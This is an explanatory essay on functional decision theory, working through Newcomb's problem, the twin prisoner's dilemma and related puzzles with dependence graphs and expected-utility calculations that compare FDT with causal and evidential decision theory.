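# How functional decision theory reasons through the standard Newcomb-like problems

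## Newcomb-like problems and three ways of judging a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT), a recent proposal, treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure, the fixed rule that takes her from her beliefs, goals and observations to an act. She asks which output would turn out best, counting every place where the procedure runs or where someone has predicted it. FDT has two older rivals. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act only by what it would cause, while one who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) judges it by what it would indicate. All three theories lead to the same act in most everyday choices, but they lead to different acts in a family of puzzles descended from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised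 and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to his colleagues in 1969.

Two papers make most of the case for FDT. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a preprint from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out the theory at length. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) argues for it in the *Journal of Philosophy*, and a workshop version of that paper dates from 2017. *New paper*, the MIRI post announcing the workshop version, describes FDT as a generalisation of the programmer Wei Dai's "updateless" decision theory and as the successor to the theory Yudkowsky developed in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). Kocurek, however, notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that some of FDT's verdicts are very counterintuitive, and that the theory needs an account of reasoning from impossible suppositions,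 which its proponents admit they lack.

### Expected utility

Under all three theories, the agent should maximise expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much she values an outcome. To find an act's expected utility, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, supposing she does the act, and adds up the results. Suppose a raffle ticket costs $30 and pays $100 with probability 0.4, and otherwise nothing. If she buys it, she gains $70 with probability 0.4 and loses $30 with probability 0.6, so the expected utility of buying is 0.4 × 70 − 0.6 × 30 = 10. The expected utility of not buying is 0, so she should buy.

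The sum treats dollars as utility, as does every case below. A dollar figure represents how much an outcome matters to the agent, whatever she cares about. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same convention, so one of their problems counts being left to die in a desert as a loss of $1,000,000.

The theories differ in how they interpret "on the supposition that she does the act". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes an evidential and a causal reading of the phrase. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an agent who may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If a friend heard that she had taken the $1, he would guess that she had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she were to take the $1 instead of the $100, with everything else about the scene unchanged, she would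 be $99 worse off. EDT uses the first kind of supposition, which treats the act as news. CDT and FDT both use the second, but they differ on how much of the scene to hold fixed.

### What makes a problem Newcomb-like

A decision problem is Newcomb-like when something that matters to the agent correlates with her choice but is not caused by it. In Newcomb's original problem, the agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. Agents who take only the opaque box therefore tend to get the million, even though their choice does not cause the money to be there.

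Newcomb's problem does not depend on its science-fiction details. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis reduced it to three conditions: the agent may take or leave a thousand; she may also receive a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she receives it; and she receives the million if and only if some potentially predictive process has the outcome that would warrant predicting that she leaves the thousand. The process can run before, during or after her choice, and nobody needs to form a belief based on it. A replica of the agent facing a replica of her predicament could serve as the process. Lewis pointed out that an ordinary person in the same predicament could too, if that person is enough like her, and the problem is then a prisoner's dilemma.

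With the puzzle in view, the three rules can be put in a sentence each:

- CDT: judge each act by what it would cause, holding fixed everything the act does not cause.
- EDT: judge each act by how good an outcome the agent should expect, given the news that she does it.
- FDT: judge each act by what would be so if the agent's decision procedure gave that act as its output.

In the raffle they come to the same thing, because everything that correlates with buying the ticket is something that buying it causes.

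### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the shortest problem where the rules lead to different choices, an agent plays against her psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent's payoffs are as follows.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
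|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent reasons that her choice has no effect on her twin's, so she must use the same probability *q* that her twin cooperates when she evaluates each option. Cooperating is then worth 1,000,000*q*. Defecting is worth 1,001,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*), which simplifies to 1,000,000*q* + 1,000. Defecting is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of *q*. This is an example of causal dominance, in which one act does better than another in every state of the world that the acts do not causally affect. She defects, her twin reasons the same way and also defects, and each of them gets $1,000.

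An EDT agent treats her own choice as evidence about her twin's, so the probability she assigns to the twin cooperating depends on which option she is considering. Let *p* be the probability that the two choose alike. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000*p*, and defecting is worth $1,000*p* + $1,001,000(1 − *p*). With a perfect twin (*p* = 1), cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000. With a poor one (*p* = 0.6), the values are $600,000 and $401,000, so she still cooperates. The two options break even at *p* = 0.5005, a threshold that Lewis also derived, so the evidential and causal verdicts conflict even if the twin's choice predicts hers only slightly better than a coin toss would.

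The FDT agent also cooperates, but for a different reason. She asks how the reasoning that she and her twin are both following should conclude. If it ends in cooperation, both cooperate and she receives $1,000,000; if it ends in defection, both defect and she receives $1,000. She doesn't consider the two cells of the table in which the players choose differently, because no single output of the shared procedure leads to them.

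Lewis rejected this, holding that defecting is rational however alike the two players are, and however certain they are of choosing alike, because neither player's choice affects whether the other defects. He and the FDT agent agree that no signal passes between the rooms and that twins who cooperate end up richer than twins who defect. They disagree about what would have happened had the agent cooperated in a case where both twins defected. Lewis says she would have got nothing, because her choice did not cause her twin's defection and so her twin would still have defected. The FDT agent denies this, because for her to have cooperated, the procedure would have had to give a different output, and it would then have given that output in the other room as well.

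Lewis returned to the matter in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), where he traced the whole division to the conditionals that each side finds persuasive. Those who take one box in Newcomb's problem are moved by indicative conditionals ("if I take one box I will be a millionaire"), and those who take both are moved by counterfactual ones ("if I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand"). FDT doesn't fit neatly on either side. It uses counterfactuals, as Lewis wanted, but they cover more than the effects of the physical act, and in the twin case they support the choice he rejected. Someone who doubts FDT will ask what justifies an agent in using counterfactuals of that kind.

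### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a relation they call subjunctive dependence, which they explain with pocket calculators. Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too. The displays match because both machines compute the same sum, even though the machines may differ in design and no signal runs between them. If that sum came to something else, both displays would be different. Yudkowsky and Soares say that each machine's behaviour subjunctively depends on the function it computes.

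This relation does not require a common cause. Calculators on Earth usually share some engineering history, but two well-made calculators at opposite ends of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently, would agree just as well without it. The calculators also need not be perfectly reliable. A cosmic ray might corrupt one display, which makes the inference from one machine to the other less secure but still reasonable.

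Now suppose that a calculator in Paris is pink and that, by coincidence, one in Tokyo is pink too. The colours are correlated, so someone told that they match could infer one from the other, just as with the sums. But if the owner in Paris had bought a green calculator instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, whereas if the answer to the sum were different, both displays would change. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of the relation. For example, a scribe who copies down whatever the Paris calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different.

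FDT treats an agent's choice as the output of her decision procedure. Her twin's choice also depends on that procedure's output, as does the forecast of a predictor who has modelled her accurately, just as two calculators' displays depend on the same sum. When she imagines choosing differently, she imagines a change in everything that depends on the procedure's output and holds the rest fixed, including whatever merely correlates with her choice. *Cheating Death in Damascus* phrases the advice as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

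The analogy is good, but it assumes we know which function is being computed. We do know this when someone enters 6288 + 1048 into a calculator. It is much less obvious whether two people, or a person and someone else's model of her, are computing the same function, and Yudkowsky and Soares set aside the question of how an agent would find out. The relation also gets its meaning from supposing that the sum had come out differently, which is impossible because 6288 + 1048 can only equal 7336.

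### Five cases, and a combination that seemed impossible

FDT's best-known verdicts concern five problems. In each, something the agent cares about, or something that determines how she fares, correlates with her choice but is not caused by it.

| Problem | What correlates with the choice | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Whether a predictor has filled the opaque box | Take both boxes | Take one | Take one |
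| Smoking lesion | A lesion that causes both cancer and a love of smoking | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Whether a driver, judging if the agent would pay her afterwards, rescued the agent | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay | Pay |
| XOR blackmail | Whether the agent's house has termites, given that a predictor has sent her a certain letter | Refuse to pay | Pay | Refuse to pay |
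| Death in Damascus | The city where Death, having predicted the agent's move, will wait | No stable answer | Stay | Stay |

The EDT column shows what the theory recommends in its plain form. Some of its defenders have proposed refinements under which an EDT agent smokes but also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

For a long time philosophers supposed that a consistent agent could not both take one box and smoke. The idea comes from a 1978 paper by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Their example, as Yudkowsky recounts it, was about King Solomon rather than smoking. Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He knows that kings who do such things are often overthrown, but only because they tend to be uncharismatic, and their sneaky bearing provokes revolts. Sending for the woman would be evidence that he has such a bearing, but it would not make his bearing worse.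 Gibbard and Harper remarked that Newcomb's problem "has the same structure as the case of Solomon."

In the version of the smoking lesion that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. In both this problem and Newcomb's problem, a background process that her act cannot affect determines whether she gets the million, and taking a sure thousand is evidence that she won't get it. An agent who ignores every correlation she does not cause will take the thousand in both problems, so she smokes and takes both boxes. An agent who considers every correlation will decline the thousand in both, so she refrains from smoking and takes one box. To smoke and take one box, she would have to consider the correlation in Newcomb's problem but ignore it in the smoking lesion, and this description gives her no basis for treating them differently.

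Nozick had already challenged those who would take only one box to name a difference between Newcomb's problem and cases like Solomon's that justified following dominance in Solomon's case but not in Newcomb's. He added that failing to find one would not prove them wrong, since those who would take both boxes would then have to explain why Solomon's case seems so clear and Newcomb's does not.

Yudkowsky's preliminary reply was that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem differ even by CDT's own standards. If a CDT agent could bind herself before the predictor examined her, she would gladly commit to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill it. But she would see no point in committing not to smoke, because that commitment would not cause her to be free of the lesion.

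This defeats the claim that the structures are identical. But a causal decision theorist can grant all of it and still take both boxes. An early commitment is a cause of the prediction, but the choice itself comes too late to be one, and at the moment of choosing the agent has no more influence over the box than over the lesion. To get from "she should have committed herself" to "she should take one box now", an advocate of FDT needs a difference that remains after the prediction has been made. Yudkowsky and Soares locate it in subjunctive dependence. The predictor made the forecast by modelling how the agent decides, so the forecast depends on the output of the agent's procedure, just as one calculator's display depends on the sum the other is also computing. The lesion contains no such model, and its link to her smoking is more like the matching colours.

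## How a functional decision theory calculation is done

An agent who believes that a twin or a predictor shares her decision procedure still has to use that belief to calculate a number for each option. Yudkowsky and Soares have her use a dependence graph, a diagram with a node for each variable in the problem. An arrow from one node to another means that changing the first variable would change the second. The arrow can represent ordinary causation, as when a calculator's display affects what a scribe copies down, or the way the display depends on the sum.

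The calculation then goes as follows.

1. List the variables: the acts open to the agent, anything she might observe before acting, whatever else affects the outcome, and the outcome's value to her.
2. Draw the dependence graph and attach probabilities to it. For each input the agent might receive, include a decision node, which stands for the output of her decision function on that input.
3. Find the decision node for the input she has actually received.
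4. Set that node to one of her options.
5. Follow the arrows out of the node and recompute every variable they lead to. Leave all other variables as they were.
6. Work out the expected utility of the result, then go back to step 4 until every option has a figure.
7. Take the option with the highest figure.

### An imperfect twin

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a prisoner's dilemma small enough to work through by hand. The opponent matches the agent's choice 80% of the time and makes the opposite choice otherwise. With the payoffs used elsewhere in the paper, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0.

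The variables are the agent's act, the opponent's act, the agent's payoff, and a random variable *X* that determines whether the opponent matches her act or does the opposite. She observes nothing before choosing, so there is only one decision node. Arrows run from the decision node to both players' acts, from *X* to the opponent's act, and from both acts to the payoff.

If she sets the decision node to "cooperate", she cooperates, and the opponent cooperates with probability 0.8. The expected utility is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6. If she sets it to "defect", the opponent defects with probability 0.8, and the expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperating is slightly better, so she cooperates. If the opponent matches her with probability *m*, the expected utility is 2*m* for cooperating and *m* + 3(1 − *m*) for defecting, so cooperating is better only when *m* is above 0.75. Against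 an opponent who matches her 70% of the time, she would defect.

A CDT agent instead sets the node for her own act, and the only arrow out of that node leads to the payoff. The opponent's chance of cooperating is therefore the same whichever act she sets. Defecting has an expected payoff 1 higher than cooperating, so she defects, as she did against the perfect twin.

### Setting a variable and learning its value

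Steps 4 and 5 make up an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(variable = value). An intervention differs from conditioning, the ordinary way of updating on new information. If the agent learns that the scribe who copies a calculator's display wrote 7336, she will conclude that the display probably showed 7336. But if she imagines forcing the scribe to write 7336, she has no reason to change her belief about the display.

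The arithmetic behind this is simple. In a graph with no loops, the probability of a complete state of affairs is a product with one factor for each variable, namely the probability of its value given the variables that have arrows into it. For the calculator and the scribe this gives

P(display, note) = P(display) × P(note ∣ display).

When the agent conditions on the note, she keeps both factors and rescales, which also updates her probabilities for the display. When she intervenes on the note, she deletes the factor P(note ∣ display) and leaves P(display) unchanged. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) defines an intervention this way for any number of variables. One can also picture an intervention as cutting every arrow into the chosen node and then conditioning on that node as usual.

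Intervening on a node removes the arrows into it, so if a node has none, conditioning on it gives the same result as intervening. This is why an EDT agent facing the imperfect twin also gets 1.6 and 1.4. Her act always matches the decision node there, so learning her act means learning the node's value. The EDT and FDT figures can differ when something besides the decision node influences her act, or when she has made an observation.

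### The three equations

All three theories fit one general formula, in which the expected utility of an act *a*, for an agent who has observed *x*, is

EU(*a*) = Σⱼ P(*a* ↪ *o*ⱼ; *x*) × U(*o*ⱼ).

Here *o*ⱼ runs over the possible outcomes, U(*o*ⱼ) is the utility of each, and P(*a* ↪ *o*ⱼ; *x*) is the probability that the outcome would come about if she did *a*. Yudkowsky and Soares use "hypothetical" for the imagined version of the world in which she does *a*. They compare it to notes on scratch paper, which help her evaluate an option but are not beliefs. EDT, CDT and FDT differ on how she should build the hypothetical, and so on how she should interpret the hooked arrow. In 1999, the philosopher James Joyce proved a theorem that derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs, without specifying how to interpret the arrow. Yudkowsky and Soares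 rely on this theorem to place FDT in the same family as EDT and CDT.

Filling in the arrow gives one equation for each theory.

| Theory | The act it selects |
|---|---|
| EDT(*P*, *x*) | argmaxₐ E(V ∣ OBS = *x*, ACT = *a*) |
| CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) | argmaxₐ E(V ∣ do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*) |
| FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) | argmaxₐ E(V ∣ do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = *a*)) |

The symbols mean the following.

| Symbol | Meaning |
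|---|---|
| *P* | The agent's probabilities. For FDT these also cover the outputs of mathematical functions, such as the value of 6288 + 1048 |
| *G* | The graph. For CDT its arrows are causes; for FDT they also include logical and mathematical dependence; EDT does without one |
| *x*, OBS | What the agent has observed, and the variable that records it |
| *a*, ACT | One of the available acts, and the variable for what she physically does |
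| V | The utility of the outcome |
| E(V ∣ …) | The expected value of V under whatever stands to the right of the bar |
| argmaxₐ | The act *a* that makes the expression after it largest |
| do(…) | An intervention, as opposed to conditioning |
| FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) | The decision node for the input *x* |

An EDT agent conditions on her act, a CDT agent intervenes on her act, and an FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision function. If an EDT agent is certain that she won't do something, she cannot condition on doing it, so her calculation leaves that act out. CDT and FDT agents can still evaluate such an act, because an intervention can set a variable to any value, however improbable.

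The FDT agent intervenes on her decision function, but she chooses an act, not a better function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* notes this because the slogan about intervening on one's algorithm could suggest otherwise.

### What the agent does with an observation

Unlike the CDT equation, the FDT equation does not condition on the observation "OBS = *x*". A CDT agent updates her probabilities on what she sees. An FDT agent keeps the probabilities she had before looking and uses the observation to select which decision node to intervene on. If she sees *x*, she sets the node for *x*, and if she sees *y*, she sets the node for *y*. She still responds to evidence, since the two nodes can have different outputs.

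Suppose a $30 raffle ticket with a $100 prize is sold on quiet days and busy days, which are equally common. A ticket wins with probability 0.6 on a quiet day and 0.2 on a busy one, and a sign at the door shows which kind of day it is. A CDT agent who reads "quiet" conditions on it and calculates that buying has an expected value of 0.6 × $70 − 0.4 × $30 = $30, so she buys.

To evaluate buying, an FDT agent who reads "quiet" sets her "quiet" decision node to "buy". In her hypothetical, the day is quiet half the time, and she then gains $30 on average. The other half of the time the day is busy, and her "busy" decision node controls what she does, which is worth some amount *k*. Buying is therefore worth 15 + 0.5*k* and not buying is worth 0.5*k*, so she buys too. Her calculation includes busy days even though the sign she has read rules them out, but they add the same amount to both options,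 so they don't affect her choice.

Soares and Fallenstein note that conditioning on what one has observed is usually the best plan anyway. The busy-day terms would stop cancelling if someone predicted what the agent would do on reading "quiet" and the prediction affected what happened on other days. The rule matters in Parfit's hitchhiker because of a similar dependence.

MacDermott and colleagues call a theory "updateless" if its agents evaluate a decision rule without conditioning on what they have observed, and they show that this is separate from the kind of dependence the graph's arrows represent. An updateless CDT agent, who intervenes on her decision rule in a graph of physical causes, still defects against her twin, while an FDT agent modified to condition on her observations still cooperates. FDT's two departures from CDT therefore need separate defences.

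They also consider an updateless form of EDT, in which the agent conditions on her decision rule and needs no graph of logical dependence. They think it seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers regard as questionably defined, such as the smoking lesion, and is probably an adequate substitute. If they are right, much of what FDT adds is unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a version of FDT that uses conditioning, but they set it aside because they have no definition of probabilities conditional on a false logical sentence, such as the claim that a function gives an output it does not give.

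### Choosing a whole policy

In the form of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses a policy, which assigns an act to every possible observation. She sets her whole decision function to each policy in turn, works out how everything that depends on the function would change, and calculates the expected utility. She then picks the policy with the highest expected utility and takes the act it assigns to what she has observed. In the raffle there are four policies. Buying only on quiet days is worth $15, always buying is worth $10, never buying is worth $0, and buying only on busy days is worth −$5. She picks the first and, having read "quiet", buys a ticket.

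Yudkowsky and Soares use the act-by-act equation because it is easier to explain, and say that choosing acts rather than policies makes no difference in the problems they discuss. As far as they can tell, it matters only in certain problems with several agents. Suppose two copies of an agent are in separate rooms, marked 1 and 2, and are paid only if one says "left" and the other says "right". If the copy in room 1 works act by act, her best answer depends on what she thinks her function outputs in room 2. If she thinks both answers are equally likely there, her options tie, and two copies who break ties the same way will say the same word and get nothing. If they choose policies instead, both can settle on "left in room 1, right in room 2" and get paid.

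Soares and Fallenstein also give an argument for the rule about observations. An agent who selects policies can always select the one that an agent who conditions on the observation would follow, whereas the conditioning agent cannot always follow the best policy. Selecting policies can therefore never do worse, judged before the observation arrives. A critic can accept this and still ask why an agent who has already made the observation should care how her plan looked beforehand.

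### A variable for one's own output

The FDT agent's model contains a variable for the output of the calculation she is carrying out. This isn't circular, because she doesn't need to know the output before she computes it. She sets the variable to "cooperate" and works out the consequences, then does the same for "defect". She never runs her decision function inside the model, so the calculation doesn't loop endlessly. Her prior opinion about the output doesn't affect the comparison, because setting the variable overwrites that opinion.

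The variable FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) is therefore different from FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*), the act that the calculation outputs. Underlining a symbol means that its current value goes into the variable's name, so if *x* is 3, Zx̲ is the name "Z3".

The model contains a variable whose name describes the model, so that description would have to include the variable and its name, and so on without end. Yudkowsky and Soares address this with a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, which shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves. Programmers call the technique quining, and it also works in English, as in this instruction: Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction again. The instruction doesn't need to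 contain a complete copy of itself, because it uses the same phrase first as a command and then as the text to copy. A model can refer to itself in the same way, by containing a recipe for its own description.

### Which steps need judgement

Once the graph and the probabilities are given, steps 3 to 7 are mechanical, at least for small problems. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the equations would be intractable for a model containing all of a person's beliefs, and they work with the smallest models that capture each case. Steps 1 and 2 are not mechanical. Soares and Fallenstein assume that the lists of possible acts and observations are already given. The graph is also an input, and nobody has yet found a general method for deriving one from observation and experiment.

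Two constraints limit how the agent may draw the graph. The first, from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, is that nothing in the world may have an arrow into the decision node, because the function's output is fixed once its inputs are given. If a drug or an illness affects what the agent does, she must draw it as changing which inputs the function receives or as affecting her behaviour by some other route.

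The other constraint is that the graph may not contain a loop. A loop can arise whenever the agent sees a prediction of her act before she acts, because the act then depends on the prediction and the prediction on the act. If she resolved to do the opposite of whatever she saw predicted, no prediction she saw could be accurate. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by drawing the prediction as dependent on her decision rule, which specifies what she would do in response to each thing she might see. The predictor can be right about this rule whatever she resolves to do.

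People can disagree about which graph is correct, and the verdict can depend on the answer. An agent who is unsure can calculate an option's expected utility under each graph and weight the results by her confidence in each, as *Cheating Death in Damascus* allows. Suppose the agent facing the imperfect twin assigns probability *r* to the opponent's act depending on her decision function, with the 80% match, and 1 − *r* to its not depending on it. Her expected utility from cooperating is 0.2 higher than from defecting if the dependence exists and 1 lower if it doesn't. She should therefore cooperate only if 0.2*r* is greater than 1 − *r*. This requires *r* to exceed five-sixths, so she cooperates if she is 90% confident in the dependence and defects if she is 80% confident.

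Yudkowsky and Soares use graphs because they are easy to formalise and picture, but the theory doesn't require them. They acknowledge that some functional decision theorists don't fully endorse these equations. Any other formal version would still need to specify what depends on what, as the arrows do.

### When the theories must agree

Yudkowsky and Soares state a condition under which the choice of theory makes no difference. If the agent's act causes everything that correlates with it, apart from the decision node that the act itself depends on, then

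E(V ∣ ACT = *a*) = E(V ∣ do(ACT = *a*)) = E(V ∣ do(FDT(P̲, G̲) = *a*)).

The original raffle, without the sign, meets the condition, so buying a ticket is worth $10 on all three calculations.

The equation covers problems in which the agent observes nothing before deciding. If she has seen a sign first, CDT and FDT can give different figures, as when the CDT agent valued a quiet-day ticket at $30 and the FDT agent found a margin of $15. Both theories still rank the options the same way as long as the decision node affects only what she does when she reads that sign.

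The theories can also agree when the condition fails. The prisoner's dilemma is still Newcomb-like when the opponent's choice matches the agent's only 70% of the time, but CDT, EDT and FDT agents all defect. EDT and FDT agents both value cooperation at 1.4 and defection at 1.6, and a CDT agent defects regardless of how often the choices match.

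## Newcomb's problem: taking one box

An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem for much the same reason that she cooperates with her twin, except that a prediction replaces the twin's choice. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, box A is transparent and holds $1,000, box B is opaque, and the predictor has been right in 99% of similar cases. The predictor has already filled B or left it empty. Philosophers call taking only B one-boxing and taking both boxes two-boxing.

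| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The three calculations

The FDT agent observes nothing relevant before she chooses, so her dependence graph needs only one decision node. Arrows run from this node to her act and to the prediction. A separate variable, with no arrows into it, represents whether the predictor is correct, which has probability 0.99. The prediction determines what is in box B, and her payoff depends on the box's contents and her act.

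If she sets the decision node to "one box", she takes B alone, and B is full unless the predictor made a mistake. The expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. If she sets the node to "both boxes", B is full only if the predictor made a mistake. The expected utility is then 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box.

She reasons that if the procedure she is running outputs "one box", the predictor has probably filled B, and if it outputs "both boxes", the predictor has probably left B empty. She would rather have the million, so she concludes "one box".

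A CDT agent instead sets the node for her physical act. No arrow runs from that node to the prediction, so she uses the same probability *q* that B is full whichever act she is considering. The payoffs match those of the twin prisoner's dilemma, so the calculation is the same. Taking B alone is worth $1,000,000*q*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so she takes both.

The CDT agent knows that she will take both boxes and that the predictor has very likely foreseen this, so she should set *q* at about 0.01. Taking both is then worth $11,000 to her, the same as to the FDT agent. The two agents disagree only about the value of taking B alone, which is $10,000 to the CDT agent and $990,000 to the FDT agent.

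An EDT agent conditions on her act, so she assigns a probability of 0.99 to box B being full given that she takes it alone, and 0.01 given that she takes both boxes. Her expected payoffs are therefore $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as the FDT agent's. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for her one-boxing payoff, although they use the same 99% chance of a full box.) Unlike the FDT agent, she treats her act as evidence about her predisposition. One-boxing would be a sign that she is predisposed to one-box, and people with that predisposition tend to get rich.

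This makes her choice depend on what she already believes about herself. If she is certain that she will take both boxes, Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT leaves one-boxing out of the comparison, so she takes both. Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, disputes this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that many writers on probability allow conditioning on an event of probability zero. Even if the value of one-boxing were undefined, he sees no reason to rank it below the defined value of two-boxing.

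### How accurate the predictor must be

An FDT agent takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is far below 99% accuracy. Let *t* be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever way the agent decides. The two options break even when $1,000,000*t* equals $1,000*t* + $1,001,000(1 − *t*), which gives *t* = 0.5005. An EDT agent facing her twin has the same threshold.

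The threshold is this low because the guaranteed $1,000 is small compared with the $1,000,000 prize. If box A holds *S* and the prize is *M*, the threshold is ½ + *S*/(2*M*). With $100,000 in box A, the predictor would have to be right more than 55% of the time, and with $500,000, more than 75%. With $1,000,000 in box A, she would gain nothing by leaving it behind, even if the predictor were perfect.

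A predictor can also have a good track record without giving her a reason to take one box. Suppose 99% of people take one box and the predictor predicts "one box" every time. It is right 99% of the time, but it fills B for everyone, so anyone who takes both boxes gains an extra $1,000. One-boxing is better only if the chance that B is full if she one-boxes exceeds the chance that it is full if she two-boxes by more than *S*/*M*, which is 0.001 in the standard problem. A predictor that is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers meets this condition, since the two chances are 0.99 and 0.01.

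For an FDT agent, the difference must also come from the prediction's dependence on her decision function. She may doubt this dependence if, for instance, she suspects that the predictor uses group statistics. Suppose she gives probability *r* to a graph in which the prediction depends on her function as described above, and 1 − *r* to one in which it doesn't depend on it at all. One-boxing gains her $979,000 if the dependence exists and costs her $1,000 if it doesn't. She should one-box if 979,000*r* exceeds 1,000(1 − *r*), so *r* needs to be only a little above 0.1%. At these stakes, FDT's own method can still give her reason to take one box even if she thinks its graph is probably wrong for this predictor.

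### An agent who expects a full box

An FDT agent who understands her own reasoning can foresee that she will take one box, so she can be 99% sure that B is full. It seems she should now change her mind and take both, since a CDT agent with the same confidence would value two-boxing at $991,000 and one-boxing at $990,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she does not carry this confidence into her hypothetical for two-boxing. She believes that B is full because her decision function outputs "one box". To imagine taking both boxes, she has to imagine the function giving a different output, and the prediction depends on that output too, so B is probably empty in that hypothetical. They compare this to supposing that Fermat's last theorem is false, in which case one would expect certain curves to have different properties as well.

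If she decided on one box, inferred that B must be full, and then took both, that change of mind would be part of her decision procedure, which would therefore end in "both boxes". A predictor who had modelled the whole procedure would have left B empty. She could profit from changing her mind only if the predictor had failed to model the change.

This defends FDT against the charge that it undermines its own advice. Someone who thinks B's contents should stay the same in both hypotheticals will still object that the agent believes the money is already there, yet bases her choice on a hypothetical in which it probably isn't. The objection is harder to dismiss when she can see the money, as in the transparent-box version, which is equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker.

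This reasoning doesn't require the FDT agent's choice to affect the past. She can accept that no signal travels from her act back to the prediction, and her graph has no arrow from one to the other. The two are related in the same way as the calculators' displays, and it doesn't matter which machine finishes first. If a bystander seized her arm at the last moment and made her pick up box A as well, she would expect B's contents to stay the same and expect to leave $1,000 richer. She agrees with the CDT agent about what would follow from changing the movement alone, but she doesn't think this is the change to consider when deciding.

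### The dominance argument

Nozick reported that almost everyone found the right choice obvious, but that they split almost evenly over which choice it was. Many of those who take both boxes rely on an argument that doesn't depend on probabilities. Taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if box B is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. Since the agent gets $1,000 more either way, they conclude that she should take both.

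*Why Take Both Boxes?* (Spencer and Wells 2017) defends two-boxing but rejects this argument for it. The paper begins with a case in which similar reasoning is plainly bad. An extortionist in a car park threatens to smash a moviegoer's windshield unless she pays him $10. Whether she returns to a broken windshield or an intact one, she is $10 better off if she hasn't paid. But she should pay, because a new windshield costs $1,000 and paying would keep hers intact. Reasoning case by case fails here because her choice affects whether the windshield gets broken. Two-boxers therefore rely only on causal dominance, as the CDT agent did against her twin, and Yudkowsky also states their principle this way. The argument about box B still works under this principle, because the predictor has already left.

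Yudkowsky and Soares object to holding B's contents fixed. They argue that imagining the agent switching from two boxes to one while the prediction stays the same means changing her physical act without changing her decision function. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They also argue that each way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance. For an FDT agent, one output dominates another if switching to it is sometimes better and never worse, with all subjunctive dependencies held constant. If dominance were instead defined by conditioning, refraining would "dominate" smoking in the smoking lesion problem. They conclude that dominance is not a neutral test of decision theories, and that the dominance argument for two-boxing only restates how CDT assesses acts.

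The dispute is easier to see if the same four payoffs are in a different arrangement.

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

An FDT agent can hold these columns fixed because, in her graph, the decision node does not affect whether the predictor is right. She can't hold the columns of the earlier table fixed, because the node does affect whether B is full. On a CDT agent's view, the contents of B are already settled, so her act can determine whether the prediction is right but not whether B is full.

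Yet one-boxing does not dominate in this table either. It pays more if the predictor is right and less if the predictor is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares say that switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off when the dependence is held constant, but against a 99% predictor this is true only on average. One-boxing would dominate if the predictor were perfect, because the right-hand column would drop out. Otherwise the FDT agent has to use probabilities and again compare an expected $990,000 with an expected $11,000. The two-boxer's argument doesn't need probabilities, which is much of its appeal.

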